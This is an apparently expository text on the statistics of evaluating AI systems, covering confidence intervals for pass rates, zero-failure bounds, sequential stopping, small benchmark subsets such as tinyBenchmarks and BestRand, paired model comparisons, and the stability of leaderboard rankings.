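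Arawjo tested a wider range of methods on samples of 15 to 100 items, using both invented data and random samples from large benchmarks, and examined their worst-case and average performance. For a single pass-or-fail score, the Wilson interval again performed best, and evalstats selects it automatically. The ordinary bootstrap, which redraws single items instead of whole sources, did poorly in the simulations, with intervals that were too narrow in nearly every setting. If a system passes every item, each redrawn sample also has a perfect score, so the bootstrap interval has no width either.

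The package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. All these methods assume that the items are independent. If the items share a few sources, the Wilson formula is still right, but the number of items is the wrong value to use for n.

### When a test finds no failures

Safety tests often look for failures that should almost never happen, so a common result is none at all. The usual interval would then run from 0% to 0%. To find out what the result really allows, let p be the failure rate. The chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

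p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If a system completes 1,000 trials without a failure, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 0.30%. (A two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end, gives 0.37%.) With one failure in 1,000 trials, the one-sided limit rises to 0.47%. A system that handles a million requests a day could fail 3,000 times a day and still have a 5% chance of completing 1,000 trials with no failures. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

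The limit applies only to the population that the trials came from. Suppose a system fails on 5% of requests in one language, which makes up 1% of its use, and never fails otherwise. Its overall failure rate is 0.05%, and 1,000 random requests will show no failures 61% of the time. The resulting limit of 0.3% is correct for the system's users as a whole, but a firm that works entirely in that language will see a failure rate almost 17 times as high. Random requests from ordinary users also provide no limit on the failure rate for requests from people trying to make the system misbehave.

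The trials must also be independent. An evaluator might run 100 prompts ten times each and count 1,000 trials. If the prompt alone determines whether the system fails, the repeats add no information, and the test rules out only failure rates above about 3%. If an evaluator instead runs 1,000 different prompts built from 20 templates, and all prompts from a template have the same result, the test rules out only failure rates above 14%.

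### Stopping when the score looks stable

Evaluators who stop a test once the score no longer moves much may stop too early. An average always moves less as the sample grows, because each new result has less weight. After 100 pass-or-fail items, the next one can change the score by at most one point. In the running example, going from 100 to 110 random tasks typically changes the score by only 1.3 points, while the score is still typically about four points from the truth.

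Using the confidence interval instead of the score to decide when to stop can still end a test too early. Suppose an evaluator runs at least ten items and stops once the usual interval extends less than five points either way. A system with a true success rate of 90% has a 35% chance of passing all of the first ten items. The interval then has zero width, so the evaluator stops and reports 100%. With a Wilson interval, which would run from 72% to 100% here, the test would continue.

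Stopping on a good result also biases the average score upward. For example, a developer runs one of the company's tasks, drawn at random, stops if the system passes it, and otherwise runs a second random task. If the true pass rate is 74%, the reported score is 100% with probability 0.74, 50% with probability 0.26 × 0.74, and 0% otherwise, which averages 83.6%. Longer tests reduce the bias but don't remove it.

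*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the guarantee of an ordinary 95% interval assumes a number of items fixed in advance, and can fail when the evaluator uses the results to decide when to stop. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each item, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The evaluator can therefore stop at any point, for any reason, and the last interval is still valid.

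A simplified version with checks after 100, 200, 400 and 800 items, and so on, shows how this works. The evaluator divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the checks, with 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second, and half as much again for each later one. However many checks there are, these chances never add up to more than 5%. For a score near 74%, the intervals extend this far on either side:

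| Items | Usual interval | Interval that allows for repeated checks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.6 points | 9.8 points |
| 200 | 6.1 points | 7.7 points |
| 400 | 4.3 points | 6.0 points |
| 800 | 3.0 points | 4.6 points |

The freedom to stop at any time requires wider intervals. If the number of checks is known beforehand, the stricter thresholds that Arviv and colleagues took from clinical trials widen the intervals less.

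Pilditch instead relies on the Bayesian view that the stopping rule does not affect what we can conclude from the data. A Bayesian analysis combines the results with a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each success rate was before the test. Ten passes and two failures lead to the same conclusion whether the evaluator planned to run 12 items or stopped there because the estimate seemed precise enough.

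Bayesian 95% intervals contain the true success rate 95% of the time on average over systems whose success rates follow the prior, whatever the stopping rule. A confidence sequence contains the true rate at least 95% of the time for every possible success rate, including those that are unlikely under the prior. The Bayesian guarantee is reasonable for describing many ordinary systems, but it gives weaker protection against a developer who stops testing when the score looks good, especially if the prior fits poorly.

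Neither approach works if the items come in a meaningful order or the system changes during the test. Pilditch notes that the evaluation framework Inspect AI can shuffle the items but does not by default. If the company's file listed the 6,000 routine tasks first and nobody shuffled it, the score would settle at about 90% until the moderate tasks began.

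## Small subsets chosen from other models' results

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) reports that testing one language model with 176 billion parameters on HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, took 4,200 hours of GPU time. A laboratory that wants to follow a model through training would have to repeat such a run many times. To save computation, it can run a small subset of the benchmark and predict the score on the whole. Earlier models' results can help because they show which items tend to be passed or failed by the same models.

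This approach gives every new model the same items, unlike an adaptive test. It aims to predict each model's score on the full benchmark, which is a narrower goal than estimating performance on a population of tasks. A prediction that matches that score counts as perfect, whatever population the benchmark samples.

### Choosing the items and predicting the score

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) splits the problem into choosing the subset and then finding a formula that predicts a new model's score on the full benchmark from its results on the subset. In the simplest version, the evaluator draws the subset at random and uses the model's average score on it as the prediction, which requires no results from earlier models.

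Rajan Vivek and colleagues proposed the anchor points method, which treats two items as similar if the same earlier models do well on both. A clustering algorithm groups similar items, and the subset consists of the most central item from each group, called its anchor point. A new model's predicted score is its average result on the anchor points, each weighted by the size of its group. Suppose 500 items form three groups of 250, 150 and 100 (a real subset would have many more), and a new model passes the first two anchor points and fails the third. Its predicted score is 400/500, or 80%. The weights work like those of a stratified sample, but the anchor points are not drawn at random from their groups. If an anchor point is easier for the new model than the rest of its group, the method does not correct the resulting error.

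Felipe Maia Polo and colleagues published tinyBenchmarks in 2024. It fits an item response model to the earlier results, clusters the items by their estimated parameters and takes the item nearest the centre of each cluster. When a new model has run the subset, the program estimates its ability and from that its chance of success on every item it has not attempted. The most accurate version blends this model-based score with a cluster-weighted average like the one for anchor points:

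prediction = λ × weighted average + (1 − λ) × model-based score

λ = b²/(b² + σ²/4n)

Here b is the estimated bias of the model-based score, σ² is the variance of the item results and n is the size of the subset. With b = 0.03 and σ² = 0.2, λ is 0.15 for 10 items and 0.64 for 100. As the number of results grows, the prediction therefore shifts from relying mainly on the item response model to relying mainly on the results.

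Bowyer and colleagues borrow a selection method from machine learning called minimum redundancy maximum relevance. Redundancy and relevance are both measured as mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the same half of the earlier models passes both of two items, the result on one item determines the result on the other, and their mutual information is one bit. If the results on the two items are unrelated, their mutual information is zero. An item's relevance is the mutual information between its results and the models' full scores. Its redundancy is its average mutual information with the items already in the subset.

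The algorithm starts with the most relevant item, then repeatedly adds the item with the highest ratio of relevance to redundancy. A candidate with relevance 0.40 and redundancy 0.50 has a ratio of 0.8. One with relevance 0.30 and redundancy 0.20 has a ratio of 1.5, so the algorithm adds it before the other, even though it is less relevant.

For the second stage, they use regression, with the earlier models as the data points:

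predicted score = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is 1 if the model passes that item and 0 if it fails. With 30 earlier models and 50 items, infinitely many sets of weights fit the earlier scores exactly. Ridge regression chooses a single set by minimizing the squared errors plus a penalty on large weights. Kernel ridge regression, in the version that worked best, also includes the product of every pair of items, since passing both may reveal more than the two passes counted separately. Fifty items have 1,225 pairs, but the calculation needs only a 30-by-30 table of similarities between the earlier models.

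This selection method favours items of medium difficulty, so the subset is not representative of the benchmark and its plain average would be a poor estimate of the full score. The regression instead predicts the full score from the subset results, which makes the prediction depend on the new model behaving like the earlier ones.

### Similar models and stronger models

Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods on seven benchmarks from a public leaderboard, with 30 earlier models and a subset of 10% of the items. In the main test, the earlier models covered the same range of ability as the new ones. In another, all the earlier models came from the weakest half of the leaderboard, and the new models were its top 30%. The table shows the average error in percentage points:

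| Method | New models similar to the earlier ones | New models stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum redundancy, kernel ridge regression | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Anchor points | 3.8 | 9.0 |
| Random subset, plain average | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Random subset, difference estimator | 2.4 | 2.9 |

For similar models, a plain random subset would need about 27% of the items to be as accurate as minimum-redundancy selection is with 10%. With only 15 earlier models, the method did not reliably identify the informative items, and tinyBenchmarks had smaller errors. The method's advantage also depends on pass-or-fail scoring. On summaries with graded scores, trying thousands of random subsets worked about as well.

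Much of the gain in accuracy comes from the regression rather than the choice of items. Zhang and colleagues compared eleven methods on 19 benchmarks, using 50 items per subset and treating three-quarters of the available models as the earlier ones. A random subset with a plain average had an error of 4.8 points. Ridge regression on a random subset reduced the error to 2.9, and choosing the best of 10,000 random subsets reduced it further to 2.7. The blended tinyBenchmarks prediction, which uses carefully chosen items, had an error of 3.3. Bowyer and colleagues also found that anchor points became much more accurate when kernel ridge regression replaced the weighted average.

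The order reverses in the second column of the table, where the new models were better than all the earlier ones. Minimum-redundancy selection was off by more than ten points, and a plain random subset beat every method except the difference estimator, whose lead was within the uncertainty of the experiment. When the earlier models were drawn from the weakest 70% instead of the weakest half, minimum-redundancy selection was still off by 7.6 points.

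Zhang and colleagues had found the same failure a year earlier. For stronger models, ridge regression on a random subset of 50 items was off by 13.6 points, compared with 4.6 for the plain average. With 200 items, the regression was still off by 11.1 points, compared with 2.0 for the plain average. The regression estimate was converging on a wrong value, as a score from a biased sample does.

One explanation is that the penalty in ridge regression pulls predictions towards the average of the earlier models. Suppose those models averaged 40%, and the formula underestimates every departure from that average by a fifth. A model that scores 50% on the full benchmark is then predicted to score 48%, an error of 2 points, but one that scores 80% is predicted to score 72%, an error of 8. The subset can also be too easy. If the new model passes every item that separated the earlier models, its results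 show that it is better than they were, but not by how much.

Bowyer and colleagues also left out whole model families, such as all the Qwen models, and predicted their scores from the others. Minimum-redundancy selection was again off by 1.5 points, so a model's being new is not a problem in itself. The regression failed when a model performed at a level absent from the data it was fitted to.

The difference estimator avoids this because Zhang and colleagues fit a regression to each new model's own results. The regression predicts the new model's result on an item from the earlier models' results on that item. As with stratified samples, the predictions only correct the plain average for a draw of unusually easy or hard items, so it does no harm if they are all too low.

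For stronger models, this estimator beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but only slightly. With 50 items, its error was 4.0 points and the plain average's was 4.6. With 200 items, both were 2.0. Doubling the random subset from 50 to 100 items reduced the error more, to 3.1. Zhang and colleagues write that twice as many random items also beat every method for similar models, but their own averages contradict this. The error was 3.3 points with 100 random items and 2.7 with the best method on 50 items.

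### Very small subsets

Developers often want to know only which of two models is better, and can then tolerate some error in both scores. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) measured how far apart two models' scores on the full benchmark must be for a subset to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time (guessing would be right 50% of the time). They had recorded results from several hundred models, used those of up to 300 to choose items, and tested subsets of 10 to 1,000 items.

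With ten items, no method could reliably order models less than 3 points apart on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro or 6 on BIG-Bench Hard. Anchor points did by far the best at this size. On MMLU, tinyBenchmarks needed a gap of 12.5 points and a random subset needed 20. Ten well-chosen items can therefore separate a weak model from a strong one, which random items often fail to do.

This advantage disappears as the subset grows. From about 250 items, random selection was competitive with the other methods on the three large benchmarks, and all the methods could detect gaps of two points or less. At 1,000 items, anchor points were the worst method. Yauney and colleagues suspect that uneven cluster sizes are the cause. On MMLU-Pro, 47% of the 1,000 clusters contained a single item, while the largest tenth of the clusters held half the benchmark, so a few anchor points each represented many items.

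Models that developers compare often have similar scores. Among 32 models with 8 billion parameters, 51% of pairs differed by at most five points on MMLU-Pro. With 25 items, no method could reliably order those pairs. Even with 1,000 items, most methods could not order the 21% of pairs within two points of each other. The models in this study scored between 10% and 59% on MMLU-Pro, so the results provide little evidence about how well the methods separate today's best systems.

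With 100 items from MMLU-Pro, anchor points gave larger errors in estimated scores than a random subset but ordered the models better. This can happen when a subset is too easy or too hard for all the models alike. For example, if it adds five points to every model's score, the scores are wrong but the order doesn't change.

### The common shift

In November 2026, Ling, Zhong and colleagues worked out in *Random is Almost Enough?* how large this shared error, which they call the common shift, is likely to be. The common shift is the subset score minus the full score, averaged over all tested models. It equals how much easier the drawn items are, on average, than the benchmark as a whole.

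Suppose every model's results have the same standard deviation σ across items, and the results of any two models have the same correlation ρ. The evaluator draws n of N items at random and tests M models on them. The standard deviation of a single model's error is cσ, where

c = √((N − n)/(n(N − 1)))

This is the usual square-root rule with the correction for a finite pool. The errors of the M models are correlated, because all the models face the same items. They behave like results from one source in a cluster sample, so the variance of their average contains the design effect:

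variance of the common shift = c²σ² × [1 + (M − 1)ρ]/M = c²σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/M]

As M grows, the second term in the last bracket vanishes, but ρ remains. Testing more models therefore averages out the errors particular to each model, but not an error they share.

For example, take 100 of 500 items, with σ = 0.45 and ρ = 0.5. Then c is 0.0895, and a single model's typical error is 4.0 points. The next table compares this case with one in which the models' results are unrelated:

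| Models tested | Typical common shift | Chance of a shift above 5 points | Typical shift if ρ were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 points | 21% | 4.0 points |
| 10 | 3.0 points | 9% | 1.3 points |
| 100 | 2.9 points | 8% | 0.4 points |
| Unlimited | 2.8 points | 8% | 0 |

About one random subset in twelve therefore makes the models as a group look more than five points better or worse than they are, however many the evaluator tests. Ling and colleagues attribute the correlation between models' results to how developers build them. Many models share an architecture and much of their training data, and some learn directly from other models' outputs, so they succeed and fail on the same items.

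The same formula explains why most random subsets do well. Each model's error is the common shift plus a model-specific error, which in this example also has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. When the shift is zero, the average absolute error across models is 2.3 points. A shift of two points raises this only to 2.8, because it reduces some models' errors while increasing others'. About half of all draws have a shift smaller than two points. A shift of five points moves nearly every model in the same direction and raises the average error to 5.1. Most random subsets therefore have average errors near the low end of the range, with a long tail of subsets that do much worse.

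These calculations assume that the errors follow a bell curve and that σ and ρ are the same for all models. Neither assumption holds exactly, but Ling and colleagues found that the predicted distributions closely matched the measured ones on many benchmarks.

### BestRand

If most random subsets are good and a few are bad, an evaluator can gain a lot by avoiding the bad ones. Ling and colleagues propose a method called BestRand, which has four steps:

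1. Draw a random pool of items four times as large as the intended subset, or the whole benchmark if it is smaller than that, and run five earlier models on the pool.
2. Calculate each of these models' average score on the pool.
3. Draw 128 random candidate subsets from the pool, and measure how far the five models' scores on each candidate are from their scores on the pool (by the sum of the squared differences).
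4. Keep the candidate with the smallest distance, test every new model on it, and report the plain average.

Step 3 requires no new runs, because the results on the pool already contain those on every candidate.

The five scores serve the same purpose as the controls that Gini and Galvani matched when they picked 29 Italian districts. Matching them helps only to the extent that they predict how easy an item is for the new models. If the five models account for a share R² of the variation in easiness, perfect matching would multiply the standard deviation of the common shift by √(1 − R²). In the example with 100 of 500 items, an R² of 0.5 would reduce it from 2.8 points to 2.0, and the chance of a shift above five points from 8% to about 1%. If the five models' results did not predict easiness at all, the chosen candidate would be just another random subset. The method does not use a regression,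 which could become inaccurate when applied to a much stronger model.

Ling and colleagues tested BestRand on 70 benchmarks, giving every method that uses earlier results the same five models. These are the average errors in percentage points on the 44 text benchmarks and the ten agent benchmarks:

| Benchmarks | Method | 2% of items | 10% of items | 20% of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | BestRand | 6.3 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
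| | Random subset | 7.4 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| | tinyBenchmarks | 7.5 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Agent | BestRand | 11.9 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| | Random subset | 13.3 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| | tinyBenchmarks | 13.1 | 6.0 | 3.8 |

Errors are larger on the agent benchmarks, probably because several of them are small. Two percent of Terminal-Bench is about two tasks.

BestRand improves on a random subset in every column, by between 10% and 20%. On the text benchmarks, a random subset needs about 27% of the items to match the accuracy of BestRand with 20%. For a benchmark of 1,000 items, the difference is roughly 70 extra items for each new model. BestRand needs 4,000 runs in advance (five models on a pool of 800 items), so without earlier results it starts to save runs only after more than 50 new models. When the results already exist, the improvement requires no extra runs.

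The comparison leaves out two strong competitors: minimum-redundancy selection with kernel ridge regression, and the difference estimator. It therefore doesn't show whether BestRand would beat them when more earlier models are available.

### How the results fit together

The four studies seem to disagree about whether careful selection is worthwhile. They gave the methods very different amounts of information, though, and tested them on different kinds of new model:

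| Study | Earlier models | Best for similar new models | Result for stronger new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | 5 | BestRand | BestRand best, random second |
| Bowyer and colleagues | 30 | Minimum redundancy with kernel ridge regression | Only the difference estimator beats random |
| Zhang and colleagues | About 60 to 340 | Ridge regression on the best of many random subsets | Only the difference estimator beats random |
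| Yauney and colleagues | Up to 300 | Anchor points for tiny subsets, no clear winner from about 250 items | Not tested |

Pass-or-fail results from five models can form only 32 patterns, so hundreds of items look identical, and an item response model or a clustering algorithm has little information to tell them apart. This probably explains why tinyBenchmarks was no better than a random subset in Ling and colleagues' test but clearly better in Bowyer and colleagues' main test. When Ling and colleagues supplied results from hundreds of earlier models on a dozen benchmarks, the methods that learn from past results caught up with BestRand.

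Anchor points performed badly in one study and well in another partly because the studies used different measures. Ling and colleagues looked mainly at errors in the score, while Yauney and colleagues looked at which model in each pair ranked higher, which doesn't change when both models' scores shift by the same amount.

The strength of the new models matters more than the number of earlier ones. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, ridge regression predicted poorly even with results from more than 200 earlier models, because none of them was as good as the models it had to predict. The studies agree that stronger new models hardly affect the accuracy of a random subset. Ling and colleagues also used older models to choose subsets, each with 20% of the items, and tested the subsets on newer models. BestRand was off by 1.7 points, a random subset by 2.0 and tinyBenchmarks by 2.3.

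A laboratory testing variants of a model it knows well can reasonably use minimum-redundancy selection with regression if it has results from 30 or more comparable models. A random subset with a plain average is safer for a model that may be better than all earlier ones, and scores usually attract the most attention in that case. BestRand or the difference estimator can make the estimate from a random subset somewhat more precise.

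### The full benchmark as the limit

All the errors in this section are measured from the score on the full benchmark, which has an error of its own. Suppose the company from the running example draws 500 of its 10,000 tasks at random to make a benchmark, then tests its system on a random 100 of those. The subset score is typically 3.9 points from the benchmark score, and the benchmark score is typically 2.0 points from the true 74%. The variances add, so the total standard error is 4.4 points, the same as for 100 tasks drawn directly from the 10,000. A perfect method for choosing subsets would remove the 3.9-point error but not the 2.0-point error.

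Yauney and colleagues tested whether carefully chosen subsets are tied too closely to the items they came from. They chose subsets from one half of a benchmark and used them to rank models on the other half. This worked almost as well as on the original half when they selected from the benchmark as a whole, and slightly less well when they selected from each subject separately. But both halves came from the same makers and the same sampling frame, so the test could not reveal a fault that the two halves share.

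If the company had drawn its 500 tasks only from those with automatic tests, the expected score would be 80% instead of 74%, and a perfect subset of the 500 would reproduce that 80%. It would also reproduce the effects of tests that reject correct solutions and of items the model saw in training. The earlier models' results can't correct these faults, because those results come from the same items.

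## Whether differences and rankings survive a new sample

Someone choosing between two systems usually cares more about which one is better, and by how much, than about their exact scores. If both systems answer the same items, subtracting one score from the other removes the error that both scores share.

### The variance of a paired difference

Let x and y be the two systems' results on an item. Suppose both results have a standard deviation of σ across items, and the correlation between them is ρ. Then

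variance of (x − y) = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

If the evaluator draws n of N items at random, the variance of the average difference is this value times (N − n)/(n(N − 1)), the same factor as for a single score. For 100 of 500 items and σ = 0.45, the typical errors are:

| Correlation between the systems' results | Error of each score | Error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 points | 5.7 points |
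| 0.5 | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 0.8 | 4.0 points | 2.5 points |
| 0.95 | 4.0 points | 1.3 points |

The difference between two systems' scores is steadier than either score only if their results have a correlation above 0.5. Random variation between attempts can keep the correlation below that. Suppose the company compares its system with another, and both have the same chance of success as each other on each task. With one attempt at each of 100 random tasks, the results have a correlation of 0.26, and the difference has a standard error of 5.3 points, compared with 4.4 for each score. With ten attempts at each task, the averages have a correlation of 0.78, and the difference has a standard error of 1.7 points, compared with 2.5 for each score. Repeated attempts therefore help more with comparing similar systems than with estimating either one's score.

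### Counting the items on which two systems disagree

Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, and need to know whether this has made it worse. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of a test that Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. The test considers only the items that one model passes and the other fails. If the models are equally good, each of these items is equally likely to favour either model.

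Suppose the company runs its full model and a compressed version on the same 500 random tasks:

| | Compressed model passes | Compressed model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Full model passes | 349 | 21 |
| Full model fails | 9 | 121 |

The full model scores 74.0% and the compressed model 71.6%, each with an interval of about four points either way. These intervals overlap heavily, but the results on individual tasks give fairly good evidence that compression did some harm. The models disagree on 30 tasks, and the full model does better on 21 of them. A fair coin lands heads at least 21 times in 30 tosses only 2.1% of the time.

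Kübler and colleagues consider a model with 50% accuracy whose compressed version gives a different result on 10% of items. They calculate that treating the two scores as independent overstates the standard error of the difference by a factor of about 2.2. In one of their experiments, a compressed Llama model scored 0.79 points lower across several datasets. This drop was indistinguishable from noise using the usual error bars, but under the paired test, the probability of so large a drop arising by chance was less than 0.002%. With enough items, the test detected drops of only 0.3 points.

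Items that two models both pass or both fail don't show which model is better. Removing almost half of MMLU-Pro still left most of the items on which models disagreed. The shortened test detects a decline at about half the cost, but its scores no longer estimate accuracy on the full MMLU-Pro.

### The smallest difference a benchmark can detect

Before running a comparison, an evaluator can work out how large a difference it is likely to reveal. At the usual 5% level, a measured difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, the measured one would fall short half the time. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

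detectable difference = 2.8 × σ × √(2(1 − ρ)/n)

This assumes n independent items from a large population. With σ = 0.45, it gives:

| Items | Different items for each system | Same items, ρ = 0.5 | Same items, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8 points | 12.6 points | 8.0 points |
| 500 | 8.0 points | 5.6 points | 3.6 points |
| 2,000 | 4.0 points | 2.8 points | 1.8 points |
| 12,000 | 1.6 points | 1.2 points | 0.7 points |

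A benchmark with 500 items, such as SWE-bench Verified, will often fail to detect a real lead of three points, so two systems may not be equally good even if it shows no significant difference between them. When items share sources, the smallest detectable difference grows by a factor of the square root of the design effect for the differences.

The same formula gives the number of items needed for a planned comparison. With ρ = 0.5, detecting a five-point lead takes about 640 items, and detecting a two-point lead takes about 4,000.

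### A thousand redrawn benchmarks

In *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025) tested what happens to a leaderboard when only the sample of items changes. They started from BLINK, a benchmark of visual questions that people can answer at a glance. In one task, the model has to say which of two marked points in a photograph is closer to the camera. In another, it has to find the point in a second picture that corresponds to a marked point in the first. BLINK has only about 100 questions for each task.

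The team built VPBench, a much larger pool of questions for the two visually prompted tasks, and drew 1,000 random sets of 100 questions for each task. They did the same with MME, an ordinary visual benchmark that relies more on knowledge, and compared nine models on each. Accuracy varied considerably more between sets on the visually prompted tasks than on MME. The models' ranks also varied more, and some VPBench sets changed the order completely.

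Feng and colleagues attribute the contrast to the difference in scores. Models typically score 30% to 60% on new perceptual tasks and 80% to 90% on mature ones, and pass-or-fail results vary most when accuracy is near 50%. With 100 items, the standard error is 5.0 points at 45% accuracy and 3.6 points at 85%, so the harder task needs about twice as many items for the same precision.

This can account for only part of the reordering. On BLINK's own depth questions, seven of the nine models had fairly high scores that were very close together, between 70% and 78%. Suppose two models are truly two points apart and their results correlate at 0.5. A random set of 100 questions will put them in the wrong order about 33% of the time, and a set of 1,000 about 8% of the time. Nine models make 36 pairs, so if many of those pairs are this close, almost every small set will put at least one pair in the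 wrong order.

A developer who picks the most favourable of 1,000 random sets would typically improve a model's standing against one competitor by more than three standard errors, which here is almost 15 points. Each set is a random sample, but choosing one after seeing the results removes the protection that random selection gives.

Marker style also changed the models' ranking. Llama 4 Scout did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash on depth questions with red markers and worse with blue ones. Adding more questions with red markers would not reveal this, because the benchmark would still have sampled only one style. The team recommends averaging over several styles.

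### Testing stability with half the items

Most benchmark makers have no larger pool to draw from, but they can check how stable a ranking is by dropping some of their own items. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), a benchmark of 899 questions, reports how the order of the top ten models changed over 1,000 random draws of its questions. It compares the orders using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.

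These results are easy to overrate, because each draw is part of the benchmark with which it is compared. If a draw keeps a fraction f of the items, its typical distance from the full benchmark is √((1 − f)/f) times the full benchmark's own sampling error:

| Items kept | Kendall's τ | Same leader | Size of the disturbance, relative to the benchmark's own sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.89 | 94% | 1.00 |
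| 70% | 0.93 | 98% | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.97 | 100% | 0.33 |

The first row is the most informative because a random half of the items differs from the full set about as much as the full set differs from the population. Roughly one pair in eighteen among the top ten models may therefore be in the wrong order. Keeping 90% of the items is too mild a test. According to the paper, the benchmark cannot distinguish models that score less than about two points apart. The formula for paired differences gives nearly the same threshold, 1.9 points, if σ is 0.45 and the models' results correlate at 0.8.

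### The benchmark lottery

Many leaderboards average the results from several datasets into one score. The choice of datasets is then another sampling step, usually with a very small sample. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) examined how this choice affects rankings. The problem remains, although the models in the study are long out of date.

Researchers re-ranked about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tasks, using different selections of tasks. There are 70 ways to choose four tasks out of eight, and these produced six different winners. Almost 60 of the 70 selections gave a different order for the top three or the top five. The models were mostly variants of one design, so many of their scores were probably close, which makes such changes more likely. The six winners also may not have won equally often.

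For 32 models on 19 image tasks, the rank correlation (τ) between a single task's ranking and the overall ranking averaged only about 0.60, and it was negative for some tasks. The rule for combining task scores can also change the ranking, even when the tasks stay the same. On 46 Atari games, the mean score depends heavily on a few games, such as Atlantis, where agents score orders of magnitude higher than people. Researchers therefore increasingly report the median, which ranks the agents differently.

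Dehghani and colleagues call this a lottery because a method has to suit the tasks researchers happen to have adopted. In seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, a model must judge how two or more pieces of text relate to each other. These tasks favour models that can compare the texts directly, and an equally sensible suite with other tasks might have encouraged different designs. A larger suite does not correct this preference if its makers keep choosing tasks in the same way, as with the engineer's hand-picked tasks.

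Rankings become more stable when a benchmark has more datasets and the selection is less one-sided. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of 108 data tables that contain text, treats its datasets as a random sample from a larger population. It estimates that the rankings from two independent benchmarks of 54 datasets each would have a τ of about 0.86, with 7% of model pairs in opposite orders. The estimate depends on the assumption of random sampling, but the datasets were not drawn at random from a list.

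### Choosing datasets that preserve the ranking

If datasets overlap in what they measure, a few of them may reproduce the ranking from a whole suite. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, choose those few using only descriptions of the datasets, without any model results. Their farthest-first method represents each dataset as a point, starts with the one farthest from the average, and then repeatedly adds the dataset farthest from its nearest selected neighbour.

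The table gives the Spearman correlation between the ranking from the selected datasets and the full ranking, averaged over selections of 2 to 20 datasets. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical.

| Suite | Datasets in the suite | Farthest-first | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time series | 112 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Text | 57 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Recommender systems | 30 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

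For time series, the best method reached 0.95 with only five datasets. But the gains over random selection are small, and the comparison slightly favours farthest-first because its results use whichever description of the datasets worked best. For recommender systems, the descriptions were apparently only weakly related to which models do well.

A high correlation for the whole ranking can also hide errors at the top. On the text suite, Gusev and Zaytsev measured how close to first place the best model ranked on the selected datasets, on a scale where 1 means always first. Random selection was better at identifying the best model, averaging 0.64 against 0.44 for farthest-first.

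Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, uses earlier models' scores to choose which benchmarks a new model should run, and predicts its scores on the others. The recommended method, facility location, looks for a set A in which every benchmark has a good stand-in:

value of A = Σ (highest correlation between benchmark j and any benchmark in A), summed over every benchmark j

Suppose three chemistry tests correlate at 0.9 with each other and at 0.2 with two coding tests, which correlate at 0.7 with each other. A chemistry test alone has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 3.2, and a coding test 2.3, so the method picks a chemistry test first. A second chemistry test would then add only 0.1, because the first already correlates with it at 0.9. A coding test would add 1.3, so the method picks one next.

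Such a measure is submodular, meaning the gain from adding a benchmark can only shrink as the selection grows. For such measures, choosing the best addition at each step always reaches at least 63% of the highest possible value. An earlier version of the paper recommended mutual information instead, but Smola withdrew that recommendation after finding that mutual information's apparent advantage came from rounding noise in a tie.

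On MMLU, five of the 57 subjects, chosen in this way, explained 92% of the variance in models' scores on the remaining subjects, while five random subjects explained 89%. On a table of 49 benchmarks with two-thirds of the scores missing, no method beat a random choice. The selected benchmarks also represent only the benchmarks the evaluator set out to cover. When Smola left out one type of task while selecting, the chosen benchmarks predicted that type no better than random ones.

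### Selections tested on later models

A selection has to work for models that do not exist yet, so Smola chose five benchmarks from older models' results and tested them on models that came later. The table shows the share of variance explained in three collections of scores:

| Collection | Facility location | Random choice | Facility location, measured from the new models' own average |
|---|---|---|---|
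| HELM Lite | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Text-embedding tasks (MTEB) | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Epoch AI's data, models since January 2025 | 0.64 | 0.51 | −0.96 |

The first two columns measure errors against the older models' average, so if the new models are better overall, a selection scores better merely because its predictions reflect that improvement. The last column removes this advantage. In Epoch AI's data, where the new models were far better, the predictions were then worse than giving every new model the group's average score on each benchmark. No other selection method did better than that average either.

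The negative value may mean that all the predictions were too low, as with regression in the previous section, or that they were wrong about how the new models differ. Only the second error would make a ranking wrong, and this measure does not distinguish between the two. There is therefore much stronger evidence that a few benchmarks can show a new generation's progress than that they can rank its models.

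### Hardt's argument that rankings replicate

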